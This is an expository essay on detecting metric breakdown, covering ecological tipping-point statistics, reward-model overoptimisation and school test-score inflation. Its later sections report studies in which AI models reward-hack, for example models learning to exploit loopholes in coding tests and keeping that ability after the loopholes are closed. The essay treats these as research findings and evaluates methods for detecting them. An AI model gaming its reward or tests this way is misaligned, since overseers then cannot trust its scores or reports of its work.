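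Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) reached a less negative result in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* They found evidence of slowing before Black Monday in 1987, but mixed evidence before the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about one crash. That is not enough to show that slowing is a usable warning, because results of this kind depend on how the analyst removes the trend and on the window length.

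Crowding, where many traders follow similar strategies, could explain why variance rises alone. Imagine 100 traders who each buy or sell one share a day. If they decide independently, the variance of their combined order is 100. If similar strategies give every pair of traders a correlation of just 0.1, the variance becomes

100 + (100 × 99 × 0.1) = 1,090

No individual trades more than before, but the group's daily swings are more than three times as large. In this example, each day's orders are independent of the previous day's, so autocorrelation stays at zero. Crowding makes the noise stronger without weakening recovery.

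Slowing may also be hard to find in prices because trading removes it. If a market recovered slowly from shocks, its next move would be partly predictable, and traders could profit by betting on the recovery. Their bets would speed up the recovery. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, as is the idea that crowding raises variance, because index prices do not show who holds what. Bad news can also raise variance. Measuring how similar traders' positions are would be a better way to watch for crowding, similar to the count of agreeing active strategies in minority-game research.

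### Why past collapses make the signals look better

The studies of whales and market crashes started from events already known to have happened. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this way of choosing cases to the prosecutor's fallacy. Few innocent people would match a particular blood sample, but in a large city that can still be dozens of people, so a match does not mean that someone is probably guilty. Similarly, a study of past collapses may find that most of them followed a rise in variance, but it cannot show how often a rise in variance leads to a collapse.

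Their simulations showed that the signals can also appear in systems that collapse purely by chance. Suppose each year is good or bad for a fish stock at the toss of a coin, and the stock collapses after four bad years in a row. The odds of a bad year never change, but every record of a collapse ends with four identical years, so its autocorrelation seems to rise just before the end. An analyst who had only records of collapses would find the same false warning every time.

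Repeated experiments avoid this because the researchers count every copy, whether or not it collapses. The yeast result therefore deserves more trust than a similar finding from a handful of famous disasters. Burthe and O'Brien and their colleagues also included populations that had not collapsed, which may partly explain why their results were so much less favourable.

### How many alarms would be right?

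Even an honestly conducted test can mislead if collapses are more common in it than in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of collapses and gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet periods. If half the test records end in collapse, 80% of its alarms will be right, but that share will fall if collapses are rarer in practice.

If only 2% of periods end in collapse, however, the same detector gives 16 correct alarms and 196 false ones per 1,000 periods, so about 7.5% of its alarms are right. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6% for half of its alarms to be right.

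Neighbouring rolling windows overlap, so the errors in two successive alarms are not independent. If they were, requiring two alarms in a row would help. The detector would catch 64% of collapses with a false-alarm rate of 4%, and about a quarter of its alarms would be right.

A 7.5% chance of collapse after an alarm may still justify a cheap response. It is almost four times the normal risk, and without an alarm the risk drops to about 0.5%. Pausing the nutrients added to an experimental lake costs little, so it is worth doing even if most alarms are false. Closing a fishery deprives thousands of people of their income, and after a dozen false alarms they would probably refuse another closure.

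Signals from real lakes perform far worse than this imaginary detector. O'Brien and colleagues found that the best overall signal, a statistic that combines several species' records, detected 62% of transitions in monthly data but wrongly flagged 51% of the other records. If 2% of lakes were heading for a transition, about 2.4% of its alarms would be right, hardly better than the 2% expected from picking lakes at random.

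### Trained detectors

Newer methods try to reduce these errors by using more information than the trend in one statistic. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* found severe error rates for the common signals even under favourable assumptions. It proposed fitting a model of the system to the data instead, which performed better but requires someone to choose the model.

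Machine learning offers a way to avoid that choice. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network on many simulated records from randomly generated equations. Some of the simulated systems were approaching a fold or another type of bifurcation, and others were not. Very different systems behave alike near the same type of bifurcation, so the network might recognise patterns in systems it had never seen.

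They tested it on 268 real and simulated records from ecology, climate, epidemics and experiments with heat and sound. It detected more transitions than variance or autocorrelation did, with fewer false alarms, and often identified which type of bifurcation was coming. The systems were outside the training library, so the test measured whether the method generalises. But the real records came from systems where researchers already had good reason to expect a bifurcation, and O'Brien's lake results suggest that there is often no such reason elsewhere.

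A follow-up by Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, covers bifurcations in systems that change in steps. These include period-doubling, which drivers reach when too many of them correct the same imbalance. The neural network outperformed the usual early-warning signals on simulated systems and on clusters of beating chick-heart cells. Nobody appears to have tried it on traffic or any other group of people who adapt to one another.

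O'Brien and colleagues tested a different network, EWSNet, on their nine lakes without retraining it. They used two versions, one trained on data put on a common scale and one on the raw values. The last column of the table shows how many of EWSNet's alarms would be right if 2% of records were heading for a transition.

| Version and data | Transitions caught | False alarms | Alarms that would be right |
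|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, monthly | 92% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Unscaled, yearly | 88% | 94% | 1.9% |
| Scaled, monthly | 12% | 23% | 1.1% |
| Scaled, yearly | 8% | 3% | 5.2% |

The unscaled version raised the alarm in almost every case, so its high detection rate means very little. The scaled version rarely raised it. Its yearly alarms would be right more often than the others, but it missed 92% of the transitions. Scaling is a data preparation choice that has nothing to do with the lakes, yet it changed the main failure from false alarms to missed transitions.

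EWSNet's developers recommend retraining it on data similar to the system being studied. O'Brien and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that it may explain the poor result. They add that anyone who could simulate a lake well enough to retrain the network might learn more from the simulation than from the network.

### Reading the shape of the variance curve

Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, needs neither training data nor a model of the system. The method, called TIPMOC, uses the way variance accelerates near a bifurcation. In the fishery with a fixed catch, variance is proportional to 1/√(0.25 − H), where H is the catch, so it grows slowly at first and then shoots up as H nears 0.25. Other common bifurcations have similar curves. TIPMOC therefore fits

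variance = a(c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u is the pressure, c is the estimated limit, and a, b and γ are constants that the method also estimates. It then compares this curve with a straight line. If the curve fits much better at three successive levels of pressure, it raises an alarm and reports c as the likely limit.

In simulations of several kinds of system, with 100 runs of each version, TIPMOC detected between 93% and 100% of approaching bifurcations. It gave no false alarms in 200 runs that had no bifurcation. In half of those control runs, the noise was growing steadily, and Kendall's tau averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the systems that were approaching a bifurcation. The usual test checks only whether variance is rising, so it would have raised false alarms in those runs. Checking the shape of the rise, as TIPMOC does, is a clear improvement.

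A manager could trust the alarm more than the estimate of how much room is left, because the estimated limit was much less reliable. It fell within Masuda's tolerance in 91% of runs for one harvesting model but in only 21% for a model of consumers and their food. When the alarm came early, the estimated limit also tended to be too close.

The controls included only noise that stayed constant or grew linearly, which leaves out a case that matters for markets. If crowding made the noise grow at an accelerating rate, the variance could follow much the same curve as it does before a bifurcation, and TIPMOC might raise a false alarm.

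Masuda did not apply the method to real data because there is still little experimental evidence that variance shoots up in this way near real tipping points. The simulations also used up to 50 levels of pressure, with 100 measurements at each. Collecting that many measurements from a lake sampled weekly would take about 96 years, and the pressure would have to stay constant for nearly two years at each level. Overlapping windows could reduce the data needed, but Masuda has not yet tested how well they work.

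## Can a growing gap between the metric and a held-out measure give the warning instead?

Slower recovery and rising variance are informative only if the system is approaching certain kinds of instability, and an observer often can't tell whether it is. But if the metric keeps rising while a trustworthy held-out measure of the same goal lags behind, the metric is becoming less reliable, whatever the mechanism. The size of the gap, however, is a poor guide to how close the breakdown is.

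### Size, growth and gain

Let M be the metric, H the held-out measure, and M − H the gap between them. For each extra point of M, the marginal gain is the amount H rises, and the gap's growth is the amount the gap widens. The two always add up to 1, because any part of the extra point that doesn't appear in H widens the gap. The breakdown point is where the marginal gain reaches zero.

Some gaps are harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a metric that equals the goal plus independent noise. Selecting for a high metric then partly selects for luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If both parts are normally distributed with an average of zero, the expected goal is

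M × (variance of the goal) / (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, H rises by half a point for every point that M rises. The gap between them grows without limit, even though more optimisation pressure always raises H.

The table compares this case with a metric whose benefits run out, for which H = M − 0.2M².

| Metric | H, noise only | Gap | Marginal gain | H, bending curve | Gap | Marginal gain |
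|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.80 | −0.2 |

When the metric is 2.5, the two systems have the same held-out result and so the same gap, but more pressure still helps in one and is about to do harm in the other. An alarm set at a gap of 1 would have gone off first in the harmless system. The marginal gain in the held-out measure stays at 0.5 in the harmless system and falls steadily to zero in the other. The warning sign is therefore a falling gain, since a low one may only mean that the metric is noisy.

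### Where the curve peaks

The bending curve comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues on reward models, programs trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. AI developers use a reward model's score as the metric when they train a chatbot. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges as the held-out measure. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences and used the smaller models' scores as the metric.

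In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measure the resulting pressure as a distance d from the chatbot's ordinary behaviour:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Choosing the best of 12 answers gives a distance of about 1.25, and choosing the best of 1,400 gives about 2.5. The held-out score followed the curve

H = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial gain and β sets how quickly the curve bends. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

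The gain per unit of distance is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where H peaks. At half that distance it has fallen to half its initial value, and H has already reached three quarters of its maximum. This holds whatever α and β are. The gap has no such landmark. If the metric rises by p per unit of distance, the gap at the peak is

(p − α)α/(2β) + α²/(4β)

which could be almost any size.

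The bending columns in the table use this curve with α = 1, β = 0.2 and, for simplicity, a metric equal to d, although real proxy scores were only roughly proportional to distance. The gain halves when the chatbot picks the best of 12 answers and H peaks at the best of about 1,400, so the warning comes very early in terms of the number of answers.

An observer could also extrapolate, as Wissel did with the recovery rate of a fish stock. Gains of 0.8 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.5 at 1.25 lie on a line that reaches zero at 2.5. But this depends on knowing the shape of the curve. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its high-scoring behaviour more likely, Gao and colleagues found a different formula:

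H = d(α − β ln d)

When fitted to the same two gains, this curve peaks at a distance of about 5.8, more than twice as far away. Measurements from well below the peak may not settle which formula is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d, like the first curve, fits about as well. So a falling gain is better evidence that a peak is coming than of where the peak is.

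Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to extremal Goodhart: the reward model learned from ordinary answers, so it becomes less reliable as selection favours unusual ones. The decline starts early, so a held-out measure can reveal it before the break. In Manheim's threshold models, by contrast, the marginal gain stays at 1 until the break and the gap opens only afterwards, so even careful measurement beforehand would not help. Gao and colleagues also caution that their smooth curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the metric.

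### A stopping rule from geometry

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping optimisation before performance on the goal can fall. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat faces, and the metric and the goal each correspond to a direction through it.

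An agent pursuing the metric starts by moving straight in the metric's direction. This also improves the goal if the angle between metric and goal is less than 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face of the shape, it has to move along that face, and each later turn takes it further from the metric's direction. Eventually it may be moving away from the goal while still gaining a little on the metric.

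The rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the metric's error, measured as the angle between the metric and the goal. The agent should stop as soon as the metric's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. An agent moving at an angle φ to the metric's direction gains at cos φ times that rate. If the goal's direction lies at a further angle θ from the agent's path, the goal starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. If θ is 10 degrees, the agent can continue until its gain falls to 17% of the highest rate. It must stop at 50% if θ is 30 degrees, and at 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

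This rule doesn't require anyone to measure the goal during training, but θ has to be estimated from something else, such as a sample of expert judgements or knowledge of how the metric was built. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, the agent stops sooner than it needs to. Calculating how far behaviour has moved is also difficult in large systems.

In small simulated worlds, Karwowski and colleagues found that the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule protects against the worst goal within the angle, when most of the others would have kept improving. The rule therefore makes sense only where a fall would do serious damage.

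### How many test items does it take?

Suppose agents pass about 80% of the items in a public test, and an observer wants to know whether they do 2 points worse on a hidden one. With n items in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = √(0.32 / n)

Each set needs 3,200 items for a 2-point gap to equal two standard errors. A 5-point gap requires only 512 items per set, and a 1-point gap requires 12,800.

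Even with 3,200 items, a true gap of 2 points would pass the two-error threshold only about half the time, because chance moves the measured gap up or down. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 6,500 items. If there is no gap, each check has a 2.3% chance of raising a false alarm, so ten independent checks have about a 21% chance of raising at least one.

The marginal gain is a better guide to the peak but harder to measure. To see whether it is falling, an observer has to compare the improvement in H over two successive periods. This takes three measurements, and the error in the middle one counts twice. Detecting a slowdown of 2 points at two standard errors would take 9,600 fresh items for each measurement.

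Using the same hidden items at every measurement reduces the number needed, because their difficulty cancels out. If 6% of items switch between pass and fail from one measurement to the next, about 600 items are enough to detect a net change of 2 points in H. However, repeated use eventually makes a hidden test less useful as a held-out measure. Reusing items also can't reduce the number needed to compare two different sets, such as the public test and the hidden one.

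Adding items can't reveal errors that the held-out measure shares with the metric. Suppose the metric overstates the goal by 10 points and the held-out measure shares 80% of that error. The visible gap is then 2 points, and detecting it takes 3,200 items in each set instead of 128. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a real case of shared errors, in which AI graders used a checklist to score models trained on medical and scientific questions. Weak graders' scores showed large gains that better graders' scores did not. But when the checklist left out important kinds of failure, even strong graders did not prevent reward hacking. A reliable second measure may need different criteria as well as a different grader.

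### Tests on single training runs

Recent experiments have looked for such warnings while training one model at a time, so they provide evidence about the signal but not about how it works in groups of agents. Most concern reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing the intended task.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) measures something close to the marginal gain, the rate of progress on a held-out measure divided by the rate of progress on the training reward. In one setting, this ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for two models, so both improved faster on the reward than on the held-out measure. Late in training, the reward stops rising and the ratio jumps around because its denominator is close to zero. Tracking the held-out measure against training time works better at that stage.

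*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports warnings a median of three checkpoints ahead. The checkpoints are ten versions of a model saved during training. One detector tracks the correlation between an AI judge's scores, which serve as the metric, and human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised the alarm at the fourth.

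The three-checkpoint lead is measured to the point when human raters preferred the model's answers less than half the time. Quality must have started falling before then, so part of the lead may come after the breakdown point. The paper presents the system as needing no further human labels once calibrated, but calculating a correlation with human ratings requires collecting some. An earlier version, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also used the same 2,156 labelled episodes to tune its thresholds and to report accuracy, so the reported accuracy may be too high.

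The stress test can partly replace human ratings. It changes an answer's format but not its meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. If the judge's score drops, the model was probably earning points for format. The test works for that kind of cheating but misses many other failures that a held-out measure would find. On its own, it caught only 11% to 18% of cases such as confident falsehoods or invented citations, while the correlation detector caught 67% to 71%.

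#### Predicting the failure of individual answers

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested whether a statistical model could predict reward hacking on individual prompts from measurements taken beforehand. The study compared a small language model's answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints and counted a case as reward hacking when the reward rose while an AI judge's score fell.

Its AUC was 0.821, meaning that about 82% of the time it gave a case that was about to go wrong a higher risk than one that wasn't. But only 6.6% of cases went wrong, so most alarms were false. The figures imply that, at the reported threshold, it caught 30 of 38 failures and raised about 150 false alarms, so about one alarm in six was right. Its average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are right across all thresholds, was 0.256. Abahana suggests using the predictions to choose which answers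 should get an expensive review, which seems reasonable.

Even this may overstate how well the model predicts new failures. Cases were split at random, so the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test sets. Another problem is that the strongest predictor was the judge's previous score. An answer that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time, and the study counts that drop as reward hacking if the reward happens to rise. Some of the model's apparent accuracy could therefore be regression to the mean.

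The study's more useful finding is that averages can hide failures. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking but the average scores did not. In one of these settings, 12 of 128 comparisons were failures. An observer should therefore calculate the gap separately for different kinds of task, but detecting a 2-point gap would then require 3,200 items in each set for every kind.

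#### Asking the model about its own loopholes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning sign inside the model before it starts to cheat. They trained models to write programs, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and used a complete set as the held-out measure. At each checkpoint they showed the model some cheating programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and what loophole it used. Two other AI models graded the replies. Their score, PRIME, is the share of programs on which the model did well on all three questions.

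The PRIME score passed 0.35 near training step 124, about 40 steps before sustained cheating began near step 164, although the researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. The score also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current cheating rate showed. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with high scores cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with about 5% for those with low scores.

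However, the pass rate on the complete tests had already peaked at 49% near step 100, before falling to 12%. The PRIME alarm came before the obvious cheating but about 24 steps after the breakdown point. Someone tracking the marginal gain on the complete tests could have seen it shrink to zero by step 100, so the held-out measure would probably have predicted the breakdown better.

PRIME did reveal a risk that the gap could not. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly moved. They restored the loopholes after 80 steps, and sustained cheating returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the complete tests suppressed cheating without removing the ability to cheat. This resembles hysteresis, and it means that a closed gap does not prove that the system is as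 safe as it was before it learned to cheat.

A smaller experiment found less benefit from looking inside models. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model trained on arithmetic using a reward checker with a planted bug. Detectors reading the model's internal activity found cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of its answers. The model learned only obvious cheats, so the result is weak evidence about subtle ones.

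#### How much runs differ

A threshold learned from one training run may not suit the next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs in which models learned to write code, and recorded when at least half of the attempts first involved cheating. A model that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings, and using the median time from five such runs to predict the median from five others gave an average error of 23.5%.

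Deng and colleagues' simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, reduced this error to 11.3% without any training of the larger model. It uses data on how cheating spread in earlier runs on the same pool of tasks, so it requires a good deal of knowledge about the system. They also found that giving a model more attempts at each task brought cheating on sooner, which is relevant to groups because adding agents usually adds attempts.

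#### Tipping-point statistics applied to reward hacking

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) borrows the method ecologists use. It tracks how often a model cheats, removes the trend, and raises an alarm when the lag-1 autocorrelation exceeds 0.7.

The evidence behind it is hard to assess. The only real training described for this study lasted 50 steps, with a single random seed, but the table of when cheating began covers 10,000 steps, and Chauhan does not explain how the longer records were produced. The table has only 20 combinations of training method and difficulty, and cheating took hold in 8 of them.

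The alarm caught about 6 of those 8, 700 to 2,800 steps in advance, and gave no false alarms in the other 12. A detector that gives false alarms in 20% of quiet cases would still give none in 12 such cases about 7% of the time, so the claim of perfect precision is weak even if the records are sound. The method also requires measuring the cheating rate throughout, and anyone who can do that already has a held-out measure and could watch the rate itself.

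### From one optimiser to many

Under best-of-n selection, a group of agents is exactly equivalent to one agent that chooses from more answers. If N agents use copies of one chatbot, each pick the best of n answers and then all adopt the highest-scoring pick, they have together picked the best of N × n, just as the ten laboratories together select the best of a thousand methods. The table uses the earlier curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, and gives each agent 12 answers.

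| Agents | Answers in total | Metric | Held-out measure | Gap | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 120 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 2.47 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 2.90 | 1.22 | 1.68 | −0.16 |

The group passes the peak at about 117 agents, although each agent alone is only halfway to it. An agent that tested its own choices against the held-out measure would find a gap of 0.31 and a marginal gain of 0.50, regardless of how many other agents there were. Detecting that the group has passed the peak therefore requires applying the held-out measure to the answer the group adopts.

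The harm in this example is small because best-of-n pressure grows slowly with the number of agents. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 lowers the held-out measure by only 0.03. Agents that build on one another's work could go much further. Gao and colleagues assume that distances add up over successive rounds of reinforcement learning. On that assumption, if ten agents in turn each trained a shared model and moved it a distance of 0.5, the total would be 5. Selection would need about 200 billion answers to reach that distance.

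However, reinforcement learning covers more distance than selection for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using distance to compare the two methods. The relationship between the metric and the held-out measure was more similar across the two. So if a group's members use different methods, it is safer to plot the held-out measure against the metric than against an estimate of combined pressure.

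A better metric can move the peak in the held-out score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much selection a reward model can support, given the number of human comparisons it learned from. In their mathematical model, the safe value of d² grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best held-out score grew much as the theory predicted.

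For best-of-n, d² also grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. Aouad and colleagues' bounds then imply that a group examining ten times as many answers needs between ten and a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the metric reliable. They studied a single optimiser, so applying their bounds to a group assumes that the group only pools and selects answers.

In other groups, such as Manheim's Model 1.2, the agents have no shared metric to compare with a held-out measure. Karwowski's stopping rule assumes a fixed environment and a goal that adds up over an agent's actions. Neither assumption holds for an agent surrounded by others who are also changing, so a measured safe angle could later be wrong. None of these experiments varied the number of independent agents, so it is still untested whether the marginal gain falls early enough to be useful when the pressure comes from many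 agents instead of one model optimised harder.

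## What has the gap shown where many people or companies pursue one score?

American schools and AI developers have both competed for years on public tests while others ran separate tests of similar skills. Both cases resemble group overoptimisation more closely than training a single model does, because thousands of teachers or dozens of companies try to raise the same metric at once. Neither is a clear example, since nobody has measured whether one school or company could have broken the metric alone.

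### Texas

In the 1990s, Texas tested its pupils every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state released the questions afterwards, and the next year's questions looked much the same.

The held-out measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no rewards or penalties attached. Outsiders choose which schools take it, class teachers do not run it, and each pupil answers only a sample of the questions. In the 1990s, no school received a score.

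*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on both tests in standard deviations, which puts them on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 on TAAS, the state test, and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on TAAS, while pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP. The NAEP gains were therefore only about 30 to 40% as large as the TAAS gains.

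Even that may overstate the effect of the state's programme, because reading scores were rising across the country. Texan pupils of colour gained no more on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere, and white pupils gained only 0.08 more. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texan NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, but TAAS scores rose even more.

Average NAEP scores were still rising, so Texas had probably not passed the breakdown point for reading and mathematics as a whole. But the difference between white and black pupils' scores shrank substantially on TAAS while growing slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the NAEP difference in fourth-grade reading was one standard deviation, about twice the difference on TAAS. State officials were citing the narrowing on TAAS as a success.

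Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Individual pupils' TAAS scores correlated with their scores on these tests at 0.42 to 0.53. School averages normally correlate more strongly because averaging removes noise, and the averages on the three other tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88. But school averages on TAAS correlated with those on the other tests at only −0.07 to 0.21. One possible reason is that schools differed in how hard they drilled pupils for TAAS. But the sample was small and unrepresentative, and with 20 schools a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.4.

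The gap became visible slowly. NAEP tested fourth-grade reading in 1994 and 1998, so nobody could compare the gains until the second set of results came out, and Klein and colleagues published in October 2000. The evidence also looked contradictory at the time, because another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had just praised Texas for its NAEP results, according to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*. Even so, the Texas system was the foundation for the No Child Left Behind Act, according to *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*. The Act became law in 2002 and brought similar accountability to every state.

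### Kentucky

Kentucky abandoned its test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), sooner. KIRIS also brought schools rewards and sanctions, and its scores rose quickly. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

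In December 1997, officials were still celebrating five years of gains (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). The next month, a draft report recommended changes that would have delayed teachers' reward money by at least two years (Education Week, 1998). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined whether the gains were real, and Klein and colleagues cite it as evidence of inflated scores. Kentucky dropped the test after 1998, about two years after the teachers' survey. The teachers under pressure had noticed the problem early, and surveying them was cheaper than running a second test.

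Kentucky's held-out measure, NAEP, then came into dispute too. The state's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics suspected that schools had excluded more pupils with disabilities from the later test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that a researcher had checked this by looking at how similar pupils did on the state's own reading test, and had concluded that the gains were real. The Lexington Institute, a think tank, objected that the state test was KIRIS, the discredited metric that NAEP was meant to check.

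### Inflated scores or different tests?

A gap between two tests may mean only that they cover different material. If a state's curriculum emphasises fractions and NAEP emphasises geometry, good teaching of fractions will raise the state score more. Klein and colleagues concede that diverging trends do not prove NAEP right, but they doubt that reading and mathematics in Texas could be so different from elsewhere. Official comparisons have not settled the question. *Comparison Between NAEP and State Reading Assessment Results* (2008), from the federal education statistics agency NCES, compares results but not content. Low effort on a test with no stakes is a weaker explanation, because it should lower scores every year and leave the gains much the same.

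Pass rates can also show a gap between two tests when pupils have improved equally on both. Suppose pupils improve by 0.1 standard deviations on each test, but one pass mark is at the average and the other is 1.5 standard deviations above it. The first pass rate rises by 4 percentage points and the second by 1.4. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, criticise earlier comparisons for this distortion and use a method that does not depend on the pass mark or scoring scale.

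With that caution, the wider record suggests that Texas was not unusual. Olson (2007), in *Gaps in Proficiency Levels on State Tests And NAEP Found to Grow*, describes a study of 12 states from 1992 to 2006. The gaps in pass rates between state tests and NAEP reached record levels after the 2002 law. Teachers College's *Study Finds Widening Gap in Proficiency Levels between State* adds that the gaps grew or stayed stable in all the states except Massachusetts and Arkansas. Education Week (2008) compared 42 states and found that state results rose much faster than NAEP results from 2003 to 2007. An analysis for 2003 to 2005 that avoided the pass-mark problem also found faster gains on state tests.

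Researchers still dispute whether high stakes caused the inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* reviews older data from many states and finds no evidence that they did. Artificial gains in those data were more common on tests without high stakes and in states whose pupils usually scored poorly. Lax test security or reused questions could inflate scores without any official reward, so a gap alone does not show what caused it.

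### New questions for AI models

Writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty removes most of the doubt about content. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that AI developers had used since 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

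People solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder, but some AI models scored up to 8 points lower on it. With about 1,200 items in each set, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 1.6 points for a model that solves 80%, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that these models had partly memorised those problems.

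The strongest models of the time showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of these had also seen the old problems but could reason well enough to solve new ones. If so, the test had leaked, but those models' scores on it were still accurate. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved over half the new problems.

Image recognition researchers have reused test sets for longer. They had competed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for most of a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures. Models scored worse on the new images, but each point of improvement on an old test came with more than a point on the new one, so better models had smaller gaps. The progress was real, although the lower scores alone might have suggested that years of competition had been wasted.

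Results from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, are more mixed. Kaggle shows participants a public score during the contest and ranks them at the end on separate private data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants in which the team with the best public score had been tuning its entry to that score and finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, also shows large differences between public and private scores in some contests. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) found little overfitting (improvement specific to the public test items) in a photo-quality contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable entries.

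### Choosing which score to publish

Companies can also inflate a public score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

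To measure the effect of luck, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. In practice, versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also selects partly for quality.

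Singh and colleagues then trained three versions of a small model, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena questions, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

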